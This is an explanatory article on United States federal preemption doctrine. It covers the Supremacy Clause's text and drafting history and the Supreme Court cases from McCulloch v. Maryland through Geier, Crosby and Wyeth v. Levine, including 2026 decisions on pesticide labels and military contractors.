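# The Supremacy Clause and Express, Field and Conflict Preemption

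## The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

Preemption is the rule of United States constitutional law by which valid federal law displaces state law. Congress holds only the powers that the Constitution lists, while the states hold a general authority to regulate health, safety and welfare, known as the police powers. Both may have rules about the same pesticide, car or bank. When those rules conflict, the federal rule prevails under the Supremacy Clause, the second clause of Article VI of the Constitution.

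Courts divide preemption into express and implied. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute displaces state law. It is implied when no such text exists, or none covers the case, and courts infer the displacement. Implied preemption includes field preemption, where federal law exclusively governs an entire subject, and conflict preemption, where a particular state law conflicts with a federal one. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, list drugs, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive statutes shape. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state experiments, local accountability and the lawsuits through which injured people recover damages.

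### The text

The Supremacy Clause makes three kinds of law "the supreme Law of the Land": the Constitution, "the Laws of the United States which shall be made in Pursuance thereof", and the nation's treaties, both those already made and those "which shall be made".

Scholars read "in Pursuance thereof" in two ways, as Nelson and Roosevelt explain in *The Supremacy Clause*. On one reading, a statute qualifies as supreme law only if the Constitution authorizes Congress to make it. On the other, the phrase refers only to the lawmaking procedure in Article I. The choice matters little for preemption because the Constitution is itself supreme law and overrides a statute beyond Congress's powers on either reading. In *The Federalist* No. 33, Alexander Hamilton called federal acts beyond the Constitution "merely acts of usurpation." He thought the limit was obvious and would hold even if the drafters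 had left it out.

The Supremacy Clause covers treaties "made, or which shall be made," which includes treaties older than the Constitution. The drafters had in mind the 1783 peace treaty with Britain, which promised creditors on both sides that no legal obstacle would stop them from recovering their debts. Several states kept or passed debtor-relief laws that broke this promise, and British diplomats used the breaches to excuse Britain's failure to withdraw its garrisons. Under the clause, American courts can apply a treaty directly, whereas in Britain a treaty committed the Crown abroad but changed nothing in British courts until Parliament legislated.

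The rest of the sentence provides that "the Judges in every State shall be bound" by federal law, despite "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary". A state judge must therefore follow federal law even over the state's own constitution, as the Heritage Foundation notes in *Essay No. 154*. Opponents of ratification disliked this requirement. The Supreme Court calls the clause a "rule of decision", meaning that it determines which law a court applies when state and federal law conflict. It gives Congress no new power to legislate.

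### Why the framers chose judges over a veto

Before adopting the Supremacy Clause, the delegates who met in Philadelphia in May 1787 considered giving Congress a veto over state laws. The Virginia Plan would have let Congress "negative", or veto, any state law that it thought contravened the new constitution. On 8 June Charles Pinckney and James Madison tried to extend the veto to every state law that Congress judged improper. *Article 6, Clause 2*, a University of Chicago Press reprint of the debates, records Madison's argument that without a veto the only remedy against a defiant state would be force. Gunning Bedford of Delaware asked whether urgent state laws would have to wait while they travelled seven or eight hundred miles to Congress. Three states voted for the motion, seven voted against it and one was divided.

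The narrower veto failed on 17 July, also by three states to seven. Roger Sherman thought it unnecessary because state courts would refuse to apply a law that contravened federal authority. Gouverneur Morris added that if the courts failed to do so, Congress could repeal the law by statute. Madison did not share their confidence in state judges. He pointed out that Georgia's legislature appointed its judges every year and that Rhode Island's had replaced judges who would not execute an unconstitutional law. Luther Martin of Maryland then moved that federal statutes and treaties be supreme and bind the state judiciaries, and the delegates agreed without dissent. His wording closely followed a resolution in William Paterson's rival plan from June but omitted its provision for using force against a resisting state.

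On 23 August John Rutledge's amendment put the Constitution at the head of the list of supreme law. The same day, Pinckney tried one last time to give Congress a veto over state laws, this time requiring two thirds of each house, but the proposal failed by five states to six.

The choice of the Supremacy Clause over a congressional veto still governs how preemption works. Under the clause, a state law takes effect and gives way only when a judge deciding a case finds it contrary to federal law. A veto would have let Congress stop state laws before they took effect, on any political grounds. A judge needs a legal ground, which is why so much of the doctrine consists of arguments about what a federal statute means.

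### What can preempt

The Constitution and treaties can displace state law by their own force, but most preemption disputes concern federal statutes. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court set out two conditions that a statute must meet to preempt state law.

The case arose from a federal act of 1992 that made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports gambling. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its own ban, so that people 21 and over could bet at most of the state's casinos and racetracks. The college sports association and other leagues sued, arguing that the partial repeal authorized gambling. The Court agreed with that reading of the word but struck the act down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018), seven justices joined the central holding.

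The first condition follows from the text of the Supremacy Clause. Since the clause gives Congress no power, a preempting statute must rest on a power granted elsewhere in the Constitution. The second condition is that the statute must regulate private actors. Congress may forbid people to run betting shops, and that prohibition then overrides conflicting state laws. But Congress may not order a state legislature to keep a ban on its books, which the Court calls commandeering. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, the sports leagues argued that earlier cases had condemned only orders to act, while the statute at issue merely told states what they must not do. The Court found that distinction "empty" because Congress was giving orders to legislators either way. Congress may still let states choose between regulating to federal standards and leaving regulation to a federal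 agency. The Center for the Study of Federalism takes the view that the second condition, as applied in *Murphy*, slightly narrowed Congress's authority to preempt.

A provision can validly preempt state law even if its wording addresses the states. The federal pesticide statute in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) provides that a "State shall not impose" labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. This wording addresses the states, but it belongs to a scheme that regulates manufacturers, and in practice it leaves a manufacturer with one set of labeling duties. The Supreme Court enforced the provision by seven votes to two.

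*Durnell* also illustrates the settled rule that regulations can preempt state law as statutes do, provided that Congress authorized the agency to make them. The statute empowers the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue regulations to implement it. Those regulations require a manufacturer to keep using the label that the agency approved until the agency approves or requires a change. The Court treated that duty as federal law that displaced a contrary duty under Missouri law. The plaintiff objected that the EPA was exceeding its authority, and the Court cited in reply the provisions that conferred it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing alone, doubted that agency action can be supreme law.

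Preemption still requires an enacted source of federal law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued a military contractor under South Carolina law. The bomber worked for the contractor's subcontractor, and the soldier claimed that the contractor had failed to supervise the bomber. A lower court had held that federal law bars such suits in wartime, even if the contractor disobeyed the military's instructions. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed. Quoting an earlier case, they wrote that there is "no federal pre-emption in vacuo", meaning that the federal rule must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. They acknowledged a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", such as the government's purchasing contracts, where federal courts make the rules themselves and state law gives way when there is a significant conflict.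 They described that doctrine as narrow and found no such conflict in the soldier's case.

The 2026 decisions did not change the categories of preemption in the 2023 primer, but the emphasis differs somewhat. Adkins and colleagues start with the purpose of Congress, which the Court has often called the "ultimate touchstone", while the majority in *Hencely* started by looking for a text.

### The categories in one example

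In a hypothetical case, a federal rule limits a solvent to 5% of a household product, and several states pass their own rules on the same solvent.

One state sets a minimum of 6%, perhaps because the solvent stops the product from spoiling. No product can meet both this minimum and the federal maximum of 5%, so federal law preempts the state minimum. This is called impossibility preemption. The maker could stop selling the product, but the Supreme Court does not accept that as a way to comply with both laws, because almost no conflict would then make compliance impossible.

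Another state caps the solvent at 3%. A maker who stays at or below 3% complies with both federal and state law, so impossibility preemption does not apply. The state cap may still fail under obstacle preemption, which applies when people can obey both rules but the state rule frustrates the purposes of the federal one. The outcome depends on why Congress set the federal limit at 5%. If Congress meant only to guarantee a minimum of safety, a stricter state rule does not interfere with that purpose. If it weighed safety against cost and meant to guarantee that products with up to 5% could be sold everywhere, the 3% cap defeats that purpose by barring some of those products.

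A judge cannot tell from the number in a federal rule whether Congress meant it as a minimum or also meant to bar states from requiring more. Michael Herz, a law professor, describes the difficulty in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*. Suppose federal law requires a 50% cut in emissions and New York requires 75%. A company that meets New York's rule also meets the federal one, but New York has imposed a burden that federal policymakers chose not to impose.

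In a separate essay from the one with Roosevelt, Caleb Nelson denies that the Supremacy Clause itself requires the obstacle test. He would ask whether a judge can apply the state law without disregarding a directive in the federal statute, much as founding-era courts asked whether a later statute contradicted an earlier one and so repealed it. The 3% cap passes that test unless the federal statute, properly read, contains an unstated instruction that states leave sales up to 5% alone. Nelson accepts that statutes can contain such instructions but doubts that courts should presume them from a general purpose. Congress may create a federal tax exemption to attract multinational companies, for instance, without wanting to stop states from taxing them. The Supreme Court still uses the obstacle test, though it has warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into tension between state law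 and federal aims.

Now suppose that the federal statute has a clause forbidding any state requirement "different" from the federal one. The 3% cap fails by express preemption, and the court need not ask whether it would frustrate the statute's purpose. The parties would instead argue about what counts as a "requirement" and what makes it "different". In *Durnell*, both sides accepted that a duty under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is a "requirement", so the clause can cover a jury's award of damages for a missing warning just as it would cover a state labeling statute.

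Congress can also write a savings clause, which preserves some state law. If a statute generally banned different state requirements, a savings clause letting states set lower limits for the solvent would preserve the 3% cap. The real pesticide statute lets states regulate the sale or use of a pesticide, or even ban it, but forbids them to change its label. Adkins and colleagues point out that courts may find implied preemption even when a statute has an express preemption clause, and that a savings clause does not automatically protect a state law that conflicts with the federal scheme.

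A last state copies the federal rule exactly and caps the solvent at 5%. Manufacturers can comply with both rules, and an express clause that preempts only "different" state requirements does not apply. The state cap still fails if only federal law may regulate the subject. This is field preemption, which displaces even state law that agrees with the federal rule. Courts infer an exclusive field where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to add to it, or where the federal interest in the subject is dominant. The Supreme Court has found such fields in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. It has also held that detailed federal regulation is not enough by itself, since Congress and agencies often write detailed rules without intending to exclude state regulation.

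In a 1990 case the Court said that these categories are not "rigidly distinct", because a state law in an exclusively federal field conflicts with Congress's decision to keep states out. A state law can fail on several grounds, and lawyers often plead them together. In some cases the Court also starts from a presumption against preemption, which assumes that Congress did not displace the states' traditional powers unless its purpose to do so is clear.

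### How the question reaches a court

In the simplest case, a defendant raises preemption as a defense. John Durnell sued Monsanto for damages in a Missouri court, alleging that its weedkiller Roundup had caused his cancer and that the label should have warned him. This is called a failure-to-warn claim. Monsanto answered that federal law preempted the claim. The Missouri courts rejected that defense and upheld a jury award of more than $1 million, but the Supreme Court reversed. A criminal defendant can raise preemption in the same way against a state-law charge.

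A person can ask a federal court for an injunction, an order that stops state officials from enforcing a state law, before being sued or prosecuted under it. Plaintiffs had done this for so long that some lower courts thought the Supremacy Clause itself gave them the right to sue. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc.* (2015). Providers of in-home care in Idaho had sued two state officials, claiming that the state paid them less than the federal Medicaid statute required. A federal appeals court had ruled that the clause allowed them to sue.

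Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied first on the text, which directs courts what to do when laws conflict but does not specify who may sue. The records of the ratification debates discuss the clause at length and, so far as the Court knew, never mention a private right to sue. Such a right would also limit Congress, which could then never reserve the enforcement of a statute to federal officials. The injunctions in earlier cases were instead a remedy that judges had developed in courts of equity, a branch of the English legal tradition concerned with orders rather than damages. Courts issued them against federal officers as well as state ones.

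The four dissenters agreed that the clause creates no right to sue, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had also barred the judge-made remedy. The majority reasoned that the Medicaid statute let the federal health secretary withhold funds from a state that broke the rules, and that its standard for payments, "consistent with efficiency, economy, and quality of care", was too vague for judges to administer. The Idaho providers therefore had to take their complaint to the secretary.

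## 1819 to 1963: exclusive fields, obstacles and the presumption against preemption

In its early cases on federal supremacy, the Supreme Court did not sort preemption into kinds. Congress established the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 to help control the currency that state banks issued. According to DocsTeach's *McCulloch v. Maryland*, a National Archives teaching page, Maryland responded in 1818 with a tax on every bank it had not chartered. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for a unanimous Court that states may not "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operation of valid federal laws. He derived this rule from federal supremacy itself, but the Court still allowed Maryland to tax the bank's land on the same terms as other land in the state.

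*Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) concerned a New York law that gave Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton the exclusive right to run steamboats on the state's waters. Thomas Gibbons ran boats between Elizabethtown, New Jersey, and New York City with licenses under a 1793 federal act on the coasting trade, and a New York court ordered him to stop. The lawyers argued over whether the Constitution, merely by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, takes that power from the states. Marshall set that question aside because Congress had already used its power. He asked only whether a state can regulate interstate commerce "while Congress is regulating it". The Supreme Court held that New York's monopoly conflicted with the federal licensing law and had to yield, even if the state had acted within powers it still had.

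Marshall's words could support a narrow rule, that a state may not block what a federal law permits, or a broad one, that a state may not regulate a subject once Congress has done so. By the early twentieth century the Court was often applying the broad one. On 17 September 1907 Etta Reid took household goods to the Southern Railway depot in Charlotte, North Carolina, and asked the company to ship them to Davis, West Virginia. The railway had no line to Davis, and no company had filed a through rate with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The Hepburn Act of 1906 forbade railways to carry goods until they had filed and published a rate. But North Carolina required railways to accept freight whenever a customer offered it, and fined them $50 for each day they refused. The railway took six days to arrange a rate of $34.08, and Reid sued.

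In *Southern Railway Co. v. Reid* (1912), the Supreme Court ruled for the railway. Justice Joseph McKenna admitted that the federal legislation contained no words forbidding state regulation, but wrote that "the subject is taken possession of" and that when one government speaks, "the other must be silent." He could have decided the case on a narrower ground, since he also pointed out that a railway that obeyed North Carolina broke federal law, and one that obeyed federal law owed the state a penalty. In a companion case, the Court nonetheless relied on the broader ground, under which a federal statute has "only to occupy the field" and need not prohibit state regulation.

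Even in 1912, the Court did not treat every federal activity as displacing state law. McKenna accepted an earlier holding that creating the Interstate Commerce Commission did not by itself displace state railway rules. Congress or the Commission first had to act on the specific subject. In *Savage v. Jones*, decided the same year, the Court let a state add its own labeling requirements to those of the federal food and drug act.

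### Alien registration

The obstacle test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), a case about a 1939 Pennsylvania law that required non-citizens to register with the state. A federal court barred enforcement of the law, and while the state's appeal was pending, Congress passed its own registration law. The Supreme Court therefore compared the Pennsylvania law with a federal act that was not in force when the suit began.

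| | Pennsylvania, 1939 | Federal act, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Aliens aged 18 and over, with some exceptions | Aliens aged 14 and over |
| How often | Every year, for a $1 fee | Once, with fingerprints |
| Identity card | Carried at all times and shown to any police officer on demand; also needed to register a car or get a driving license | No duty to carry or show a card |
| Records | Sorted for reference, with a copy to the state motor police | Secret, unless the immigration commissioner and the Attorney General approve disclosure |
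| Penalties | For not registering, up to $100, 60 days in jail or both; for not carrying or showing the card, up to $10, 10 days or both | For willful failure to register only, up to $1,000, six months in prison or both |

An alien in Pennsylvania could comply with both laws by registering twice and carrying the state's card. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, still found the state law preempted. He listed ten expressions from the Court's earlier cases, among them "contrary to", "occupying the field", "repugnance" and "interference", and wrote that none supplied an infallible test. The Court had to decide whether Pennsylvania's law was an obstacle to achieving "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". Black cited *Savage v. Jones* in support, although the Court had upheld the state law in that case.

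Concern about foreign affairs strongly influenced the result. Black wrote that mistreating another country's citizens can cause a diplomatic crisis or a war, and that the whole nation suffers the consequences of one state's actions. The United States had also signed many treaties promising fair treatment to foreigners in return for the same treatment of Americans abroad. Any power left to the states in this field was "restricted to the narrowest of limits." Black added that the case concerned personal liberty, which set it apart from cases about state tax laws or state rules on "the labels on cans."

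Black found Congress's purpose in the history of registration. The Alien Acts of 1798 had caused a political upheaval, and Congress did not enact another registration law until 1892, when it required Chinese residents to carry identification. Later bills proposed yearly registration, fees and cards for all aliens. Opponents argued that these measures would lead to police harassment, and Congress left many of the disputed features out of the 1940 act. Pennsylvania's law contained much of what Congress had omitted. Black concluded that Congress wanted information about aliens but also wanted to spare law-abiding ones from "inquisitorial practices and police surveillance".

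Courts cite *Hines* for both field and obstacle preemption because Black used both within two pages. Just before stating the obstacle test, he wrote that where Congress has enacted a complete scheme for registering aliens, states may not "curtail or complement, the federal law, or enforce additional or auxiliary regulations". Barring states from even complementing federal law is field preemption, because the obstacle test would allow a state law that did not interfere with Congress's purpose. Black did not need to choose between the two, because he read Congress's purpose as creating a single registration system, which any second system would obstruct. In 1947 the Court cited *Hines* as a case about an exclusive field, in 1963 it quoted the obstacle test, and in 2012 it relied on the decision again in *Arizona v. United States*.

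Justice Harlan Stone dissented, joined by Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice James McReynolds. He assumed that Congress could have set up an exclusive system but found nothing in the act, the committee reports or the debates to suggest that it meant to displace state and local registration of aliens. About nineteen states had such laws or local ordinances, seven of them dating from the First World War, and Stone reasoned that Congress must have known of them. He thought the phrase "occupying the field" did not help because "Every Act of Congress occupies some field" and the difficulty is to find its boundaries. He considered two registrations no more inconsistent than two income tax returns. If Pennsylvania's police abused the system, he argued, the Fourteenth Amendment already protected aliens, and federal courts could enforce it.

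The evidence of what Congress intended for the states favors Stone's argument. Even the federal government, which argued against Pennsylvania, conceded that the debates and committee reports revealed nothing about state action, and it relied instead on a statement the President issued when signing the bill. The omission of identity cards shows that Congress did not want a federal card, but inferring a ban on state cards from that omission depends on Black's view of foreign affairs and personal liberty. Black gave reasons for treating aliens as a special case, but the test he wrote applies to any federal statute with a purpose.

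### Grain warehouses

Stone had warned against reducing state power through "vague inferences" about what Congress might have wanted. Six years later, in a case about an ordinary local business, the Court adopted a presumption against preemption that partly addressed his concern.

The United States Warehouse Act of 1916 let operators of grain warehouses obtain a federal license. Nothing in the original act was to "impair or limit" state warehouse laws, and a licensee had to post a bond guaranteeing that it would meet its duties under both state and federal law. This deference to the states weakened the license's main commercial benefit. Owners of stored grain borrowed against their warehouse receipts, and a bank wanted to be sure that the grain was at the location listed on the receipt. Some states let a warehouse move grain elsewhere while receipts for it were still outstanding. The federal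 act prohibited this, but state law could override the prohibition, so a careful banker had to follow the laws of 48 states.

In 1931 Congress amended the act to remove the language that deferred to state law, drop state duties from the bond, and make the authority of the Secretary of Agriculture "exclusive with respect to all persons" holding a federal license, which remained optional. A Senate committee explained that a licensee could then operate "without regard to State acts".

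*Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947) began when the Rice partnership, a grain dealer, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that federally licensed warehouses were overcharging, favoring some customers and mixing their own inferior grain with good public grain. The warehouses went to federal court to stop the state proceedings. Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, observed that states had traditionally regulated this business. Illinois had done so for some seventy years. The Court therefore started by assuming that a federal act did not displace the states' traditional police powers unless Congress had shown a "clear and manifest purpose" to do so.

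*Rice* is the usual citation for the presumption against preemption, although Douglas presented the presumption as settled law and cited two earlier cases for it. The justices later disagreed about when it applies. In *Rice* it was based on the history of the subject, since Congress had legislated in a field that the states already regulated.

Douglas then listed the kinds of evidence that can show such a purpose:

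- Federal regulation of the subject may be pervasive.
- The federal interest in the subject may be dominant. Douglas cited *Hines* here.
- The aim of the federal law and the type of duties it imposes may point the same way.
- State policy may produce a result at odds with the federal objective.

The last item is close to the obstacle test, though Douglas offered it as one more sign that Congress meant to supersede state law.

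Despite the presumption, the Court held that federal law preempted Illinois law on nine of the matters in Rice's complaint, including rates, discrimination between customers, the safety of buildings and the state license itself. For each matter, it asked only whether the Warehouse Act regulated it "in any way". If so, the state could not regulate it, even if the state's rule was stronger and did not conflict with the federal one. Illinois law, for example, targeted warehouses that stored the public's grain while dealing in their own. Federal law mainly required the warehouse to disclose its ownership on the receipt, and under *Rice* a licensee had to meet only the federal requirements. Illinois kept control of three matters that the federal act did not address: a warehouse's contracts with its affiliates, its contracts with other utilities, and its issue of long-term securities. One objection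 to leaving securities to Illinois was that the state might someday stop a warehouse from financing an addition that the Secretary considered necessary, but the Court called this objection premature.

Douglas acknowledged that Illinois had a plausible case for regulating alongside the federal government. If Congress had only deleted the passage deferring to the states, he wrote, there would have been a strong argument that state rules survived unless they conflicted with the act. The word "exclusive" and the committee reports persuaded him otherwise. *Rice* therefore rests more on statutory text than its reputation as the leading case on implied field preemption suggests.

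Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice Wiley Rutledge, read the same word more narrowly. The 1931 amendment made the Secretary's "power, jurisdiction, and authority" exclusive, and in Frankfurter's view this could cover only powers the Secretary had. The Secretary could revoke the license of a warehouse that charged exorbitant rates but could not set rates. Illinois could set rates, but after the decision it could no longer do so for federal licensees. On the majority's reading, Congress had thus produced a "uniformity of non-regulation". Frankfurter doubted that Congress had meant to do this without saying so more clearly, when forty states had warehouse laws by 1931 and the amended act still directed the Secretary to cooperate with state officials. He also noted that Congress appropriated $241,000 to run the program just before the amendment and $271,383 four years later, an increase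 too small to suggest that federal officials had taken over the work of forty states.

Frankfurter's objection is strongest on rates. The bankers' complaint explains why Congress wanted to displace state law on receipts and the custody of grain, but not why it would end state rate-setting and put nothing in its place. The majority answered that Congress did have a policy on rates, which was to control them through the license, and had made that policy exclusive.

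### Avocados

An avocado stays hard until it is picked, and even experienced grocers have trouble telling whether a hard one is mature. One picked too early shrivels and turns rubbery instead of ripening. In 1925 California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil by weight, excluding the skin and seed, to keep such fruit out of its shops.

Florida's growers came under a different test. Federal law allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to issue marketing orders, sets of rules for a crop in one region that took effect only if most of the growers approved. The order for South Florida, issued in 1954, judged maturity by picking date, size and weight, not by oil content. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which tried the case in 1961, heard experts who favored each method. California's own avocados, mostly of Mexican ancestry, usually passed the oil test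 when mature. Some Florida varieties could be mature under the federal order before they reached 8% oil.

The Florida growers asked the courts to stop California from applying its test to fruit that met the federal standard. They lost their preemption claim by five votes to four in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that where complying with both federal and state law is "a physical impossibility", federal law prevails and a court need not ask what Congress intended. That would be so if a federal order banned avocados with more than 7% oil while California banned those with less than 8%. The actual federal order set the earliest date for picking but did not require anyone to pick on that date, so growers of the varieties in dispute could leave the fruit on the tree a little longer, until it passed the California test. The trial court had found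 that it would still be in prime condition for sale. West Indian varieties did not reach 8% until past their prime, but they traveled too badly to sell profitably in California anyway.

Brennan then asked whether Congress had meant to exclude state law and, quoting *Rice*, required that this purpose be clear and manifest. Protecting shoppers from bad food was traditionally the states' job. The federal statute provided for "minimum standards", and its marketing orders were regional and meant to be temporary. A committee of Florida growers and handlers drafted the maturity rules each year, and the Secretary had apparently never rejected one. Brennan contrasted this scheme with a tobacco inspection statute, accepted a day earlier, in which the same Congress called uniform standards "imperative". He concluded that Congress had helped farmers organize their own marketing but had not given them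 the power to override the consumer laws of other states.

California had conceded in its pleadings that it rejected an average of 6.4% of the Florida avocados shipped there over four recent years. The figure reached 16.4% in the 1955–56 season. Brennan gave the average little weight because no one had proved it at trial, but he sent the case back for a new trial on a separate claim that California was unreasonably burdening interstate trade.

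Justice Byron White's dissent centered on the rejections. California rejected as immature six of every hundred Florida avocados that federal rules treated as mature, using the kind of physical or chemical test that the Secretary had expressly found unsatisfactory. White applied the obstacle test from *Hines*. Black, who had written that test, joined him, as did Douglas, the author of *Rice*, and Justice Tom Clark. The dissenters saw no health interest on California's side. Both governments wanted to protect the avocado trade from the damage that bad fruit did to its reputation, and Congress had authorized the Secretary to regulate fruit for "any and all markets". Standards that varied by where the fruit was grown did little harm, because each grower faced only one, but standards that varied by where it was sold subjected a single grower to several.

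White also disputed that growers could just wait. Fruit left on the tree after the federal picking date has less time to reach a shop and sell, and very mature fruit may ripen too fast to ship. These problems did not make compliance impossible, so they could not help the growers under Brennan's first test. They did count under the obstacle test if the purpose of the federal order was to move mature avocados into every market. The majority read that purpose more modestly, as orderly competition among growers in South Florida, which California's law did not obstruct.

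The two sides also disagreed about the word "minimum". Brennan thought it suggested that states could require more. White replied that an agency may set a minimum after balancing the need for quality against the burden on growers, and that a stricter state rule would then upset that balance.

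## 2000 to 2012: finding conflicts that Congress did not spell out

In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted, by one vote, much the same argument about the balance behind a federal minimum that it had rejected by one vote when White made it in 1963.

### Airbags

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seatbelt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law, claiming that the lack of an airbag made the design defective.

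A 1984 federal safety standard phased in passive restraints, devices such as airbags and automatic seatbelts that work without the occupant doing anything. Manufacturers had to fit them in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and every new car after 1 September 1989, but could choose which device to use. Honda had met the 10% requirement with other cars, so Geier's Accord complied with federal law.

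The Department of Transportation wanted passive restraints because it estimated that only 12.5% of front-seat passengers fastened ordinary seatbelts, but it had reasons to go slowly. Airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car and cost about $800 to replace, and they could injure children in small cars. Officials also had in mind the ignition interlock of the 1970s, which stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up and was so unpopular that Congress barred the department from requiring it. Introducing a mix of devices gradually would give manufacturers time to improve airbags and the public time to accept them.

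The Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) that federal law preempted Geier's suit. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, treated a mix of passive restraints and their gradual phase-in as federal objectives. Geier's claim implied a duty to put airbags in all similar cars sold in the District of Columbia, but the federal standard required passive restraints of any kind in only a tenth of a manufacturer's national fleet. That duty was an obstacle to the federal objectives under the *Hines* test.

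The federal statute also had an express preemption clause, which barred any state "safety standard" not identical to the federal one, and a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Breyer reasoned that if the express clause covered jury verdicts, the savings clause would have almost nothing left to save. He therefore read the express clause as covering only state statutes and regulations.

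But Breyer gave the savings clause no further effect. In his view, it prevented manufacturers from arguing that meeting a federal standard automatically excused them. It therefore protected suits that demanded more than a federal standard meant only as a minimum, such as a claim that a car needed antilock brakes, but not suits that conflicted with a federal standard. Otherwise, he wrote, a state could hold a manufacturer liable for windshield equipment that federal law requires.

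Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, pointed out that the statute defined a safety standard as a "minimum standard". The department had also encouraged airbags by counting each car that had one as 1.5 cars toward the quota. Breyer replied that the department had no need to cap airbags, since it feared that manufacturers would install too few. A few years earlier, the industry had planned to meet a previous rule by putting automatic belts in more than 99% of cars. That explains why there was no cap, but it weakens the argument about the mix, since suits like Geier's would have pushed manufacturers toward airbags, which they were neglecting. The argument about timing is stronger, because her claim would have required immediately what the department had chosen to phase in over several years.

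Stevens also accused the majority of rejecting the presumption against preemption, and Susan Raeker-Jordan's *A Study in Judicial Sleight of Hand* (2003) asked whether *Geier* had eradicated it. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* described *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) as a limit on preemption under *Geier*. A federal rule let manufacturers choose between two kinds of seatbelt for certain seats, but the justices unanimously allowed a suit over a minivan that lacked the safer kind. After *Williamson*, a manufacturer claiming preemption has to show that preserving its choice was a significant federal objective.

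### Burma

Four weeks after *Geier*, the Court applied the obstacle test to a state law directed at a foreign government. In June 1996 Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, to protest the country's military government. Officials kept a list of these companies. The United States Court of Appeals explained that the state could buy from a listed company in only three situations: the purchase was essential and no one else had bid, it was for certain medical supplies, or there was no "comparable low bid", meaning one no more than 10% above the listed company's.

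Suppose a listed company bids $1,000,000. An unlisted company can bid up to $1,100,000 and still exclude it, which costs the state up to $100,000 more. If the lowest unlisted bid is $1,100,001, the listed company becomes eligible. If an unlisted rival bids $1,000,000, a listed company must bid about $909,090 or less ($1,000,000 divided by 1.1) to be eligible.

Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma three months after Massachusetts acted. A trade association sued the state, and all nine justices found the Massachusetts law preempted in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Justice David Souter's majority opinion identified three ways in which it undercut the federal act:

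- **The President's control.** The act let the President ban new investment if repression grew worse, lift sanctions if Burma made progress toward democracy, and waive them for national security. The Massachusetts law applied immediately and had no end date, so the President could not offer Burma full relief in return for reform.
- **The limits on the sanctions.** The federal investment ban applied only to Americans and only to new investment, and it exempted ordinary trade in goods and services. Massachusetts also penalized foreign companies, existing investments and trade.
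- **Diplomacy.** The act directed the President to develop a joint strategy with other countries. The state law instead drew protests from allies, and the European Union and Japan brought complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization.

Massachusetts answered that it shared Congress's goal. Souter replied that their means conflicted, because Congress had decided how much pressure to apply as well as where to apply it. The conflict remained even though a company could obey both laws by leaving Burma. The lack of a preemption clause did not remove the conflict either, since Congress might have left one out only because courts dependably apply implied preemption.

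Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but objected to Souter's use of legislative history because he thought the statute's text made the conflict obvious. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs, Federalism, and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) noted that the ruling rested on narrow grounds and so left room for other state foreign policies.

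### Drug labels

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, a nausea drug, by "IV-push", a method meant to inject the drug directly into a vein. Some of it entered an artery, gangrene followed, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not specifically warn against IV-push, although giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated the risk. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial judge reduced to reflect an earlier settlement.

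The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not change a label that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) rejected that defense by six votes to three. An FDA regulation let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning as soon as it applied for approval of the change. The FDA could later reject the new wording, but Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that it would have done so, and had none. Wyeth had known of an amputation as early as 1967, and Levine had evidence of at least 20 amputations before hers.

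Wyeth also made an obstacle argument, that a jury should not second-guess how the agency had balanced risks and benefits. It relied on the preamble to a 2006 regulation, in which the FDA called its labeling standards both a "floor" and a "ceiling". Stevens, now writing for the majority, gave the preamble no weight. The FDA had earlier announced that the regulation would not preempt state law, then reversed itself without inviting comment. Congress had known about drug lawsuits for seventy years but had never passed a preemption clause for prescription drugs, though it passed one for medical devices in 1976. Stevens distinguished *Geier* because in that case the department had adopted a formal rule and recorded how it was balancing its goals.

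In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito accused the majority of letting a Vermont jury overrule the FDA, which had repeatedly reviewed the drug's label over 54 years. His argument depends on how closely the agency had considered IV-push, and the trial court found that neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given the question "more than passing attention". Breyer, who joined the majority, added that the FDA might still set a ceiling on state labeling requirements through a lawful regulation.

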